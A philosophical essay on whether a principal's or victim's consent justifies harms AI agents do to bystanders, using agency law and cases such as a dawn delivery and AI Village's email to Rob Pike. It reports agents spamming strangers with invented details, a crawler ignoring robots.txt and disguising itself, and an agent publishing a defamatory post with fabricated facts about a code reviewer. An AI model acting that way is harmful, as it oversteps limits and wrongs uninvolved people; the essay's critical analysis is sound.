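# Harm to bystanders and the limits of consent as a defence of AI agents

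## The consent defence of acting for another

People who act for others often harm someone in the course of the job. A litigator may win a judgment that bankrupts a small firm, or a campaign manager may ruin a rival candidate's reputation. A common reply to complaints about such harm is the consent defence, which holds that a harm someone does in a role is permissible because the person harmed agreed to take part in the activity the role belongs to. In the examples above, the firm chose to fight the case and the candidate chose to stand. AI systems now bargain, buy and send messages on people's behalf, and the people who deploy them can use the same defence. But it fairly obviously doesn't cover everyone these systems harm, because some of those people never took part in the activity.

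### Agents, principals and practices

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on someone's behalf that have real effects, such as sending messages, making purchases, writing code or placing bids. *Governing AI Agents*, a law review article by Kolt (2026), defined the term by technical capacity, as a system that can plan and execute complex tasks with only limited human involvement. An early commercial example was OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, which ordered groceries and booked flights by typing and clicking in a web browser. Users can give agents very loose goals. Kolt discussed a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, and asked whether such an instruction carries implicit limits on what the agent may do.

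The principal is the person or organisation whose instructions the agent follows and for whom it acts. The word comes from the law of agency. Kolt quoted the standard American statement of that law, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, under which an agency relationship arises when one person agrees that another shall act on their behalf and under their control, and the other agrees to do so. The relationship requires nothing from anyone else, even if the work will affect many other people. Lawyers do not currently count a computer program as an agent in this sense. The *Restatement* classes programs as instruments of the people who use them, so "AI agent" is a looser term than the legal one. AI developers have adopted the vocabulary. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how it wants its model Claude to behave, uses "principals"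 for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. It distinguishes principals from third parties, whose interests Claude should weigh.

The other party to a deal or dispute is the counterpart. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market that Anthropic ran among its own staff in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each received an agent with $100 to spend. The agents haggled with one another in the company's chat system. In the run whose deals were honoured, they closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them. No agent sought its principal's approval before closing a deal, though Anthropic added that it does not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world. In one run, an agent acting for an employee called Celine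 sold a folding bicycle to an agent acting for a colleague called Rowan. Celine was the selling agent's principal and Rowan was the counterpart, and both had volunteered.

A market is what philosophers call a practice. Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, used the word for any activity structured by a system of rules that defines "offices, roles, moves, penalties, defenses, and so on". His examples were games, rituals, trials and parliaments. A role, such as goalkeeper, defence counsel or bidder, is a position that these rules create, with its own permissions and duties.

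Rawls used the definition to separate two requests for justification. A boy asks his father why a certain man went to jail yesterday, and the father answers that the man robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy asks instead why people put other people in jail at all, the father has to talk about protecting the public. In the first answer he relies on the rules of the practice, and in the second he defends having them. People in roles use both kinds of answer. A trader accused of sharp dealing cites the rules of the exchange or, if someone objects to those rules, the benefits of having an exchange. The first answer may well be enough for someone who belongs to the practice. But a bystander, meaning a person whom a practice affects but who neither entered it nor authorised anyone to enter it for them, can ask why its rules should settle anything about how others treat them.

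### Badland and Roland

In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Applbaum (2000) examined whether a role can change what its holder may do to other people. He considered lawyers, executives, officials and others who act for one party by acting against another, and who claim permission to do things that would be wrong outside the role. He illustrated the problem with two imagined societies.

In Badland everyone vigorously pursues their own advantage, and only penalties deter them from harming others. Avarice talks Bully into buying a worthless painting. Bully dumps toxic waste near Cutthroat's backyard, and Cutthroat refuses to repay a loan from Avarice. Applbaum conceded that Badland might be a just society if its laws were strict enough, but it would not be a good one, and nobody would admire its people.

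People in neighbouring Roland have the same motives as those in Badland, but they never act for themselves. Each appoints a trustee who pledges to advance that person's interests, and each serves as trustee for someone else. Comity sells Arista's worthless painting to Bono, believing that she owes Arista the best price. Arista lobbies for a law that will let Bono dispose of his poisons quickly, despite the risk to Comity's health. Bono uses the legal system to get Comity out of her debt to Arista. The conflicts, manipulation and harm are the same as in Badland, but the people of Roland spend their days carrying out duties to clients and take pride in their virtue.

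Applbaum called this puzzle the problem of hired hands: how can a professional be obliged to do for a client what would be wrong to do for personal gain? Roland's case does seem better than Badland's, since the trustees are not being selfish. But only the motives are better. The buyer still ends up with a worthless painting, and the poison is just as harmful.

He considered two quick defences. The first redescribes the act, so that the trustee is "fulfilling professional responsibilities" rather than lying or poisoning. The second, which he called the no-hands solution, redescribes the actor, so that the role performs the act and the person who occupies it does not. He replied to the first that a new description does not remove the old one. Business people may say that a firm has failed to perform a contract, but the firm has still broken a promise. The no-hands solution is more attractive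 when the hired hand is software, because no human being performs the act at the moment it happens. The legal view that a program is an instrument of its user counts against this solution, and it is hard to see why morality should be more lenient, since someone who uses a machine to get a result still set out to get it.

### What a promise to the client can do

The trustees of Roland have a more natural defence: they promised. Applbaum dismissed this in a sentence. A hired assassin and a hired deceiver may both have given their word, but "a promise to wrong another has no moral force".

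Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874), had given the reason. If a promise to do something immoral were binding, a person could escape any moral obligation by promising not to fulfil it, which he thought clearly absurd. Suppose Comity has a duty not to cheat Bono. If her promise to Arista could cancel that duty, so could a promise to any friend, and the duty would protect Bono only from people who had made no such promise. Sidgwick also observed that a promise is owed to the person who receives it, and that this person can annul it. Arista can therefore release Comity from her promise, but Bono has no say in it, so it would be strange if the promise could remove his protection.

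Promises do alter some duties. In Sidgwick's example, a person who has promised all their spare money to an undeserving friend ought not to give it to a deserving hospital, even though the hospital might have had the better case without the promise. He admitted that it is somewhat unclear which duties a promise can override. One plausible difference is that the hospital had no right to the money, whereas Bono has a right not to be cheated by Comity.

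Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, argued that a promise to do wrong can be binding. His example was someone who agrees to drive the getaway car for a bank robbery. The driver can intelligibly turn up just because of the promise, and a driver who doesn't turn up may fittingly feel guilty about letting the others down. A driver whom the robbers release from the promise beforehand will feel relieved, which Owens thought would be odd if there had been no obligation to escape. He also discussed Judith Jarvis Thomson's case of someone who promises to lend a book and then discovers that it belongs to a third person. Thomson held that the promise still binds, even though the lender would have to steal the book to keep the promise.

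This is a serious challenge to Applbaum's wording, but it helps the hired hand very little. An obligation to the robbers does not make the robbery permissible, and Owens did not suggest that it does. A promise to lend the book gives the borrower a complaint against the lender but no claim on the book's owner. Owens did allow one exception, in a footnote. A sufficiently serious promise might justify shoving someone aside on the way to the bus stop, because the duty not to shove protects such a slight interest. Even then, the person who gets shoved may be owed an apology. Owens argued that someone who breaks a promise for good reason still wrongs the person they made it to, and there seems no reason to treat the duty not to shove differently. At most, then, a promise to a client helps to show that a small harm was worth doing, but it cannot show that the harm wronged nobody.

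### The defence in four steps

Consent offers more, because it comes from the person who suffers the harm. A boxer who climbs into the ring releases the opponent from the ordinary duty not to punch people. Such a release is a waiver, and only the person to whom someone owes the duty is in a position to give it, at least in the ordinary case. If the people whom a trustee harms have all given waivers, the hired-hands puzzle goes away, since the act would not have been wrong on the trustee's own account either. Put formally, the defence runs:

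1. The person harmed entered the practice voluntarily.
2. Entering a practice waives complaints against the harms that its rules allow.
3. This harm was within the rules.
4. So the harm wrongs no one.

The third premise is usually the easiest to check. The rules of boxing, for example, allow a punch to the jaw but not one below the belt. Most of the dispute about lawyers and politicians concerns the second premise. Someone who stands for office may expect smears without consenting to them, and a rule that permits smearing does not by itself make it fair. Applbaum concluded that arguments from consent either fail to justify sharp tactics or need strict conditions that real practices are unlikely to meet.

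Anthropic's office market should be one of the better cases for the defence. Participants volunteered, knowing that an AI model would bargain for them, and at least one told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". But in two of the four parallel runs, Anthropic secretly gave some participants a weaker model. A folding bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger model as the seller's agent and for $38, to the same buyer, with the weaker one. Participants did not seem to notice the disadvantage, and they rated both models' deals as about equally fair. Nobody lost money this way, because goods changed hands only under the deals from a run that used the stronger model throughout. If the deals from a run with the weaker model had been carried out, a seller could reasonably have asked whether agreeing to join the market included agreeing to a weaker agent.

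The argument as it stands also has a gap, because its first three premises are about one person and its conclusion is about everybody. To reach "wrongs no one", a defender has to show that the argument succeeds for each person the harm reaches. This is easy to miss in Roland because everyone there who suffers at the hands of a trustee has also appointed a trustee and serves as one. The story therefore contains no outsiders, while most real streets do.

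### A delivery at five in the morning

A householder tells an AI agent to find the cheapest delivery, at any hour, for a large piece of furniture. A haulier whose van stands idle before dawn has told its own AI agent to fill the empty slots at a discount. The two agents agree on five in the morning. The householder is pleased with the price and the haulier is glad of the work. At five the crew unload with the engine running, and the noise wakes the neighbours, whom nobody had asked about the delivery.

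The consent defence works about as well between the householder and the haulier as it does anywhere. Each entered the market for deliveries voluntarily and set the terms on which an agent could commit them, so neither can complain much about having to be up at five. We can suppose that the rules of that market allow early deliveries, which gives the defence its third premise. But the neighbours made no offer, accepted none and instructed no agent, so the first premise is false of them. The second premise concerns what follows from entering a practice, so it does not apply to people who did not enter. That leaves only the third premise, that the delivery was within the rules of the market, and the neighbours did not belong to that market for this purpose.

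It makes no difference that two parties consented instead of one. The haulier's agreement answers any complaint the haulier might have had. Adding a furniture shop or a payment company to the deal would add more people with nothing to complain of, but would not change the neighbours' position. Applbaum described a common defence of adversary systems, which holds that partisans on each side check the other and so produce a tolerable result. Here the haulier's agent guards against a price that is too low and the householder's agent against one that is too high, but neither has instructions about the neighbours' sleep.

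Two people could have made the same deal. But a dispatcher on the phone might have remarked that five was a bit early for the street, and the householder might have reconsidered. When agents close deals without checking back with their principals, as they did in Anthropic's market, that conversation may never happen. Kolt expects the widespread use of AI agents to harm third parties, and gives this as one reason why agents should be loyal to wider interests in society as well as to their users.

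The false premise leaves the argument's conclusion unsupported, but the delivery may still have been justified for another reason. Perhaps the neighbours did consent, by choosing to live in a town where vans come early or by ordering deliveries of their own. Perhaps someone else, the householder or a landlord, could consent for them. If neither is true, waking them needs some other justification.

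## Who is outside a practice, and whether they have tacitly consented

The neighbours who woke at five had no part in that delivery, but some of them buy furniture online, and all of them live, more or less by choice, in a town with shops and vans. A defender of the delivery could say that this makes them participants in the practice of delivery. Whether it does depends on what someone has to do to enter a practice.

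### What counts as entering

For the consent defence, a person has entered a practice if they chose to take part, knew the rules or could fairly be expected to know them, could have stayed out or left without excessive hardship, and did something that others may treat as agreement. Someone who fails all four tests is plainly a bystander. Many people pass some tests and fail others, and which ones they fail matters.

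The test of agreement is easy to overlook because people who pass the other three tests have usually agreed as well. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* recounts the philosopher's example of someone who passes those three without agreeing. Under a posted notice, everyone who enters a park must follow certain rules. A visitor may read it and walk in to enjoy the park, without meaning to take on any obligation. This visitor came by choice, knows the rules and can leave. They may still have a duty to keep off the flower beds, but that duty would not come from their agreement.

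Philosophers disagree about what consent requires. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, treated consent as a deliberate undertaking, and called the idea of giving binding consent unintentionally "a patent absurdity". Renée Bolinger, in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, held that communicating consent is enough, even when the person did not mean it. A surgeon needs to know whether an operation will wrong the patient, but cannot inspect the patient's intentions. If consent depended on those intentions, no signature could make it morally safe to operate. Similarly, someone who tells a flatmate to feel free to borrow the car, and says where the key is, cannot complain that the flatmate took it without consent.

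Bolinger attached two conditions, so that people do not consent by accident. It must be public knowledge in the community that the behaviour communicates consent, and people must generally be able to avoid the behaviour without undue burden. She also recognised a duty to ask. If a mistake would cause significant harm, mostly to the other person, nobody may rely on a weak signal when a clearer one is easy to get.

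Bolinger's account is the more favourable one for people who deploy AI agents, since an agent, like the surgeon, can judge consent only from behaviour. But not every honest mistake about consent counts as consent on her account. In one of her examples, a nurse hands a doctor a consent form and says the patient signed it, when the patient did not. The doctor is blameless for operating but still wrongs the patient and owes compensation. Someone whose agent uses a contact list that wrongly records strangers as subscribers is in a similar position.

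### From players to people who never find out

Players are the clearest participants, but even they can dispute what they agreed to. Open Casebook's *Kendra Knight, Plaintiff and Appellant, v. Michael Jewett, Defendant and Respondent* concerns a touch football game in which Knight and Jewett played on opposing sides. The only rule the players had discussed was that a two-handed touch above the waist would stop a player. Jewett played roughly, and Knight warned him that she would quit if he kept it up. He later knocked her over while intercepting a pass and injured her as he landed. Knight passes all four tests for the game. She disputes how rough a game she had agreed to, and her warning is some evidence that she had agreed to a gentler one.

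A counterpart, such as the buyer of the folding bicycle in Anthropic's office market, is much like a player, but only for that deal. A spectator is further outside the practice. Someone who buys a ticket to a cricket match knows that balls sometimes fly into the stands and can sit elsewhere or go home. By taking a seat, they arguably accept the risk of an occasional stray ball, but not of a player throwing one at them. A person in the road outside the ground, like the woman hit by a ball in the English case of *Bolton v Stone*, has not accepted any such risk.

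The recipient of an unsolicited message chose to have an address and perhaps to publish it. They entered the practice of email, which has few rules, but not the sender's campaign. They can delete the message only after it arrives, and they would have to give up the address to avoid such messages altogether. The host of a scraped website is in a similar position, because they chose to publish the pages but did not choose every use a machine might make of them.

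People described on web pages may have done nothing that could count as consent. A tenant named in a local news report about a fire did not write the report and may not know that it is online. The extreme case is someone who never learns that an agent affected them. Suppose a landlord's agent confuses an applicant with a namesake who has bad debts, and the landlord turns the applicant down without giving a reason. The applicant never joined a practice that carries the risk of mistaken identity, and cannot object to an error they don't know about.

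Where a person stands on this scale depends on the practice. The same person may be a counterpart in one sale and a bystander to another. Someone defending a harm therefore has a reason to describe the practice as broadly as possible, since a broader description includes more people.

### The reply that everyone has already joined

At its broadest, the practice is "the market" or "the open web". Nearly everyone buys and sells things and gains from the lower prices that competition brings. People who run websites gain from links and search engines. They all know, at least roughly, that rivals undercut one another, strangers send messages and machines read pages. Nobody could run a market if every sale needed a signature from each person it might affect. So, the reply goes, people who live in such a world and take its benefits give tacit consent, meaning consent by conduct or silence.

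Governments face the same difficulty, because few citizens have ever expressly agreed to obey them, and political philosophers have argued over a reply of this form for more than three hundred years. John Locke answered that people tacitly consent to a government's laws by enjoying any part of its territory, whether they own land there, lodge in a house or travel on the highway.

David Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that staying in a country is not a sign of consent when a person has no free choice to leave. A poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no such choice. Hume compared the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship while he slept. The man's only way off is to "leap into the ocean, and perish", so remaining on board does not show that he freely accepts the captain's authority. Hume added that people give implied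 consent only if they believe that the matter depends on their choice. He thought the truest case of tacit consent was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its laws. The commercial equivalent would be a trader who reads the rules of an exchange and then takes a stall.

Another of Hume's examples is an even stronger objection to the reply. He imagined a usurper who banishes the lawful prince and then rules for ten or a dozen years without any sign of revolt. The people stay and obey him, just as they would the lawful prince. If living there showed consent to the prince, it would also show consent to the usurper. Similarly, a person who goes on living in a town with a market behaves the same way whether the traders are considerate or ruthless, so staying doesn't show which sort of trading they have accepted.

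Hume did not say exactly when silence does amount to consent, and Simmons tried to. In his example the chairman of a company board announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, asks for objections and hears none. The silent members have consented to the change. Simmons thought that silence can be a sign of consent in this way only under five conditions:

1. It is perfectly clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person is aware of this.
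2. There is a definite period, of reasonable length, for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
3. It is clear when that period ends.
4. The means of objecting are reasonable, and reasonably easy to carry out.
5. Objecting does not have extremely bad consequences for the person who objects.

If members could object only by performing a back handspring, their silence would fail the fourth condition. If the chairman were also the local magistrate and jailed everyone who objected, their silence would fail the fifth.

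The neighbours' silence is not tacit consent. Nobody told them that the householder and the haulier were settling on five o'clock, so they had no period in which to object and no means of doing so. Nobody told them when they moved to the street, either. The defender might answer that they could move away. The philosopher Joseph Tussman gave a similar answer about emigration, holding that a choice can be voluntary even when the alternative is unpleasant. Simmons replied that people often cannot take with them what they value most, such as home, family and friends, so leaving may amount to a small disaster. Leaving the market is harder still, because there is nowhere outside it to go, and a person who refused to buy or sell would struggle to get food.

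Bolinger's more generous account gives the same result. It is not public knowledge that ordering a sofa communicates consent to being woken because of someone else's order, and people cannot easily avoid ordering things.

### What the reply gets right

Still, it is odd for a neighbour who has vans call at five every week to complain about this one. Simmons offered a way to explain this without calling it consent. He separated signs of consent, which express an intention to consent, from acts that only "imply consent". An act may imply consent because it suggests that the person would have agreed if asked, or because it would be pointless for someone who was not prepared to agree. It may also create the same duty that agreement would have created. A weekly customer of the five o'clock van has probably done something of this kind. But any duty that follows comes from fairness, most likely from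 the principle of fair play. *Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play* (Tosi, 2018) describes this principle as binding people who have voluntarily accepted the benefits of a cooperative scheme. It therefore does not answer a complaint from a neighbour who has never ordered anything before noon.

The same confusion arises in tort law. LexBlog (2026) published the abstract of an article by Ken Simons (not the A. John Simmons discussed above), who would drop the category of "implied consent" as too vague to be useful. He would also abolish constructive consent, under which courts occasionally treat a person as having consented even though they objected.

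Some philosophers still defend tacit consent. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit Consent and Political Legitimacy*, abandoned residence as the basis for tacit consent and defined it as the absence of active dissent. He was writing about the legitimacy of governments, which citizens can at least see and protest against. Applied to AI agents, his definition would count the rejected rental applicant as consenting, because the applicant did not protest against a mix-up they had not heard of. It would not treat the many people on the web who have objected as consenting.

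People can expect a harm without consenting to it. Anyone with a public email address expects junk mail, and anyone on a busy street expects noise, but they haven't agreed to these things, just as a candidate who expects smears hasn't agreed to be smeared. A defender can still make the weaker claim that people know what to expect. As Applbaum put it, that claim may be true but justifies very little, and consent, which would justify a great deal, does not follow from it.

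A person can expect something without consenting to it. In an example from the philosopher Pruss, a police officer acts as bait for purse-snatchers. She expects a thief to take her purse, and even intends it, but she does not seem to consent, because if she did, the taking would not be theft. The distinction also applies to ordinary precautions. A person who installs a spam filter clearly expects spam, but the filter is fairly good evidence that they have not agreed to receive it.

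### Whether publishing a page invites a machine to read it

The claim about the open web needs a separate test because publishing is a deliberate act. The owner puts a page on a server that sends a copy to any browser that requests it, and everybody knows that people do this so that strangers will read it. Publishing a page therefore communicates consent to reading it under Bolinger's conditions. It is less clear whether it communicates consent to scraping, the automated collection of web pages. Search engines depend on scraping, and most owners want people to find their pages. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) considered programs that index and archive the web good for society, but not most other bots, such as those that copy competitors' prices or harvest data.

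Site owners conventionally tell these visitors what they want through a robots.txt file at the top level of the website. The file lists the parts of the site that the owner asks crawlers to leave alone, and it can give separate instructions for particular crawlers by name. Compliance is voluntary and the file does not block access, so a crawler's operator can respect or ignore the owner's preference.

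This convention comes closer than most things on the web to Simmons's boardroom. An owner who knows about it can object in a few lines of text that any crawler can read. An experienced owner who places no restrictions on search crawlers has arguably tacitly consented to them. The case is weaker for other owners and other uses. Someone who put up a family-history site twenty years ago and has never heard of robots.txt does not know that a response is called for. An owner who welcomed search engines may never have imagined a crawler that gathers text to train a language model. A shop that blocked every crawler would disappear from search results, which for some shops would be bad enough to fail the fifth condition.

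An owner's silence also means little if an objection would have changed nothing, so it matters whether crawlers obey one. According to Pattison and colleagues, most scrapers respected robots.txt before 2024 and still do. Some early AI agents did not. PerplexityBot, from the AI search company Perplexity, ignored the files and obscured the signs by which websites recognise automated visitors. Newer agents are harder to spot because they use an ordinary browser, sometimes one in which the user is already logged in. Owners have responded with barriers such as Cloudflare's free tool Turnstile, but developers soon find ways round each new one. Owners have also turned to terms of service, and Amazon, WhatsApp and the *New York Times* all restrict automated access in theirs.

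Owners who take these measures have refused about as clearly as anyone can. A crawler that gets in anyway may be justified on other grounds, but not on the ground that the owner agreed.

Each visit costs the host very little, but the visits add up. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), an American court stopped an auction-comparison service whose crawler made up about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. Platforms have since told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one user's query may generate twenty times the traffic of a human visitor. Platforms that want to keep agents out benefit from a high figure, but Wikipedia also documented significant increases in automated traffic in reports published in 2025. Donors largely fund the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, so they pay to serve this traffic. However, most of the load still comes from scrapers that collect training data, not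 from agents acting for users.

### The agent as the user's browser

Pattison and colleagues argue that anyone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent, because the agent only exercises an entitlement the user already has. In much the same way, a surrogate who makes medical decisions for a patient exercises the patient's own authority. On this view, an agent is just another browser, and a site should not dictate which browser its readers use.

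They considered the objection that a site may forbid a user to lend an account to a friend. They answered that the friend might get for free what they would otherwise have paid for, whereas an AI agent was never going to be a customer. They argued similarly that readers may already use software that blocks adverts, so an agent that skips adverts does nothing new.

The argument seems right for a single page. A person who asks an agent to open a recipe and read it aloud is doing only what the cook invited by posting it. The argument is less convincing for large numbers of pages. A user may be free to open any one of ten thousand pages, but no user could open them all in a morning, and a host who agreed to serve human readers expected them to open pages at a human pace. Pattison and colleagues allowed for some of this by accepting server load as a legitimate reason for restricting agents, asking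 that agents identify themselves, and leaving scraping for training data unprotected. The argument also takes for granted what the user is entitled to do, which a host may dispute, as Amazon has in its lawsuit against Perplexity.

Even a perfect entitlement would only settle matters between the user and the host. Suppose the page is a forum post in which a man describes his former wife's illness. The forum lets the user read the post, so an agent may fetch it without wronging either of them. If the agent then copies the details into a report for an employer who is thinking of hiring her, it harms her, and neither the user nor the forum consulted her. Pattison and colleagues list the privacy of third parties among the legitimate grounds for restricting access, but a host who doesn't object to the visit has little reason to restrict it for her sake.

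### Rob Pike's Christmas email

On Christmas Day 2025, an AI agent emailed the programmer Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language, to thank him for his life's work. The agent was part of AI Village, a project in which the non-profit Sage gives several agents computers, email accounts and a shared goal, and lets the public watch. The goal that day was to do random acts of kindness. Pike swore repeatedly in his public reply and said he could not remember when he had last been so angry.

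Willison (2025) reconstructed the events from the project's logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic had no part in the experiment), took Pike's email address from a change he had made to Go's code. GitHub, which hosts the code, shows the author's email address to anyone who adds ".patch" to the URL of a change. About six minutes after logging the address, the agent recorded the message as sent and began looking for its next recipient. It had already thanked the designers of two other programming languages that morning.

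Pike had entered some relevant practices by using email and by contributing to a public project under an address that others could find. Programmers know that such an address may bring questions about the code, but it is not public knowledge among them that it invites messages from an experiment in machine kindness. Pike had never joined that experiment, but its terms still applied to him. The email ended with a notice that the experiment publishes conversations with its agents by default, so if he had written back to complain, his complaint could have been published too.

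A human admirer might have found Pike's address in the same way and sent a similar note without consent, and few people would think he had much to complain about. People who use email put up with some letters from strangers, partly because the time it takes to write one limits how many they get, but agents remove that limit. It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email* quoted AI Village's own summary that the agents had interpreted the goal as sending hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers. Willison noted that some weeks earlier the project's Claude agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most contained errors or inventions, and most went to addresses the agents had made up.

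Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, replied that the emails had probably wasted very little time, which is plausible for any one of them. Gizmodo reported that he defended the experiment as a way of observing how agents pursue open-ended goals. He also said that the team had now told the agents not to send unsolicited email and probably should have done so sooner. According to the summary that It's FOSS quoted, the agents went on to build a prototype where people could opt in. Bolinger's duty to ask is hard to meet by email, because a message asking a stranger for permission is itself unsolicited. A sign-up page avoids this problem by letting people volunteer without anyone having to contact them first. American law similarly requires prior consent for many automated phone calls.

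Willison objected to letting agents write to strangers without human review. Willison (2026) repeated the objection in May about another experiment, in which an agent sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to correct its mistaken orders and gave the police a diagram that they had to send back. The suppliers were counterparts because they had agreed to sell, though perhaps not to spend time fixing the agent's errors, while the police had made no agreement with anyone.

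### Scott Shambaugh and the rejected code

Scott Shambaugh is a harder case, because he had entered the same practice as the agent that harmed him, or at least one that the agent was trying to enter. He helps maintain matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, as a volunteer. Willison (2026) recounts that in February 2026 an agent using the name crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to the library's code, in response to a request labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh closed the proposal. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and linked to it in the discussion.

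Shambaugh explained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* why he had refused. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in any new code contribution, to spare its volunteers extra work. He had also set this task aside for a beginner to learn from, and had spent longer writing it up than the change itself would have taken him.

Shambaugh passes all four tests where code review is concerned, because he volunteered, knew the rules, could stop whenever he liked, and made decisions under his own name. Like any reviewer, he accepted that contributors might tell him he had misjudged their code. The blog jmason.ie (2026) reasonably questioned the idea that a project must accept whatever people offer it, but contributors may at least argue their case.

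The agent's post went well beyond an argument about code. In about 1,100 words, it used research into Shambaugh himself, included invented facts and attacked his character. Reviewing a stranger's code doesn't make someone a legitimate subject for that, even if maintainers of popular projects have learned to expect abuse. Matplotlib's rules also barred agents working without a human, so if anyone had come in without agreeing to the terms, it was the agent's side. Resigning from matplotlib that afternoon would not have let Shambaugh escape, because the post would have stayed online, where, by his estimate, about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side.

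The news site Ars Technica then covered the story and quoted sentences that Shambaugh had never written. It later admitted that AI had fabricated them. Shambaugh's blog blocked AI scrapers; he had tried to turn this setting off but couldn't work out how. He guessed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and made up plausible quotations instead. If so, blocking the chatbot did not stop it from misquoting him.

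The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published their account in a later post in the same series. The operator described the project as a kind of social experiment, claimed to have given the agent very little guidance, usually telling it to respond without asking, and denied having ordered the attack or read it before it appeared. Shambaugh thought it 75% likely that the agent had acted on its own, 20% likely that the operator had directed or approved the post, and 5% likely that a human had been posing as an AI. How much the operator is to blame depends a good deal on which of these is true, but Shambaugh had not agreed to the attack in any of them. The operator had chosen to run the experiment and could accept its risks to themselves, but the attack harmed Shambaugh's reputation.

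## Why a principal's consent cannot waive another person's rights

Even when the person harmed agreed to nothing, someone else usually did. The householder wanted the five o'clock van, and the operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh had chosen to run the experiment. A defender can therefore argue that the agent had permission to act from the person entitled to instruct it. How far that permission excuses the harm depends on what a permission is and who can give it.

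### Hohfeld's four relations

The American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld complained in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913) that lawyers used the word "right" for several different relations between people, and he distinguished four.

A claim is a right that another person do or not do something, and that person has a matching duty. A landowner has a claim that strangers stay off her field, so they have a duty to her to stay off.

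A liberty, which Hohfeld and many lawyers call a privilege, is the absence of a duty. The landowner is at liberty to walk across her own field because she owes nobody a duty not to. A liberty does not oblige anyone else to cooperate. In one of Hohfeld's examples, the owners of a salad tell a man he may eat it if he can, but they don't promise not to interfere. If he eats it, he wrongs none of them, but an owner who grips the dish so tightly that he can't get at the salad doesn't wrong him either.

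A power is the ability to change such relations. When the landowner invites a stranger to picnic in the field, she ends his duty to stay off and gives him a liberty to enter. An immunity is protection against other people's powers. The landowner has an immunity against her neighbour, who cannot sell her field or invite the public onto it. Even if he sincerely signs a document that purports to do so, her claims do not change.

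In these terms, someone who consents, as the boxer did, uses a power over their own claims. The householder had no such power over the neighbours' claims, so the neighbours had an immunity, meaning that the householder could not consent for them. This immunity is easy to overlook, and it is separate from the fact that the neighbours had not consented themselves.

### The argument from derived permission

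The argument against relying on the principal's consent has four premises:

1. A waiver releases others only from duties owed to the person who gives it.
2. The duty not to harm a bystander is owed to the bystander.
3. An agent's permissions derive from its principal.
4. No one can pass on a permission they lack.
5. So a principal's consent does not permit an agent to breach a duty to a bystander.

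The first two premises imply that the principal's agreement does not remove the duty to the bystander, so the principal may not harm the bystander in person. The other two imply that delegating the task to someone else does not make the harm permissible.

John Locke stated the fourth premise in section 135 of the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689): "nobody can transfer to another more power than he has in himself". He was arguing for limits on legislatures. He reasoned that nobody has arbitrary power over their own life or over other people's lives and property, so the people who set up a government cannot give it that power. Roman lawyers had a very similar maxim about property, that a buyer gets no better title than the seller had.

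This conclusion concerns only harms that breach a duty. If the householder's agent buys the last sofa in a sale, a slower shopper is disappointed, but probably nobody owed that shopper the sofa, so there was nothing to waive. The conclusion also does not imply that breaching a duty to a bystander is always wrong overall. An ambulance driver may be justified in waking a street's residents, but the justification is the emergency, not an employer's approval of the trip.

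### What a command excuses in tort law

Courts have long dealt with this problem in tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as trespass and battery. Under section 343 of the *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958), an agent who does something that would otherwise be a tort is still liable even if the principal commanded it or the agent did it on the principal's account. The main exception is for an agent who exercises a privilege of the principal. Section 345 limits this exception to cases where the principal is privileged to have an agent do the act and has authorised the agent to do it.

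A farmer can permit a worker to cross the farmer's own field, but not the neighbour's. A worker who crosses the neighbour's field on the farmer's orders is trespassing, and those orders are no defence against the neighbour's claim. People also cannot pass on every permission they have. A dinner guest, for example, may enter the host's house but may not send a substitute.

Section 7.01 of the *Restatement (Third)* (2006) keeps the general rule that an agent whose tort harms a third party is subject to liability to that person. Unless a statute provides otherwise, this applies even when the agent acts with the principal's authority or in the course of a job.

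The rule can be severe. In the English case of *Hollins v Fowler* (1875), a firm of cotton brokers bought thirteen bales for a client, passed them on and earned only a commission. The brokers did not know that the seller had obtained the cotton by fraud, but they still had to pay the true owner for it. They had acted honestly and on instructions, but neither the client nor the seller had any right to the cotton that could have protected them.

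The law treats an AI agent as its user's instrument, not as an employee, so the principal is the one who did the harm, and the principal never had permission to do it. Who should pay for the harm is a separate question. The American law firm Venable wrote in *Rogue AI Agents Won't Be Testifying—You Will* that the doctrines that decide when an agent's act counts as its principal's "do not expand lawful access vis-à-vis third parties". A company's AI agent can therefore stay within the authority it was given and still do something the company could not lawfully authorise.

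### People who can waive for others

The first premise is false as it stands, because some people can waive duties owed to others. If a parent agrees to an operation on a young child, the surgeon does not wrong the child by operating. The parent's power over some of the child's claims comes from the law and from the parent's responsibility for the child, and the parent must use it for the child's benefit. A parent can agree to have the child's tonsils out, for example, but cannot sell one of the child's kidneys. The premise should therefore say that a waiver releases only duties owed to the person who gives it, or to someone over whose claims that person holds a power. Most people who use AI agents hold no such power over those their agents affect. A mother who has an agent book her son's dental appointment holds it over some of her son's claims, but not over those of the other patients.

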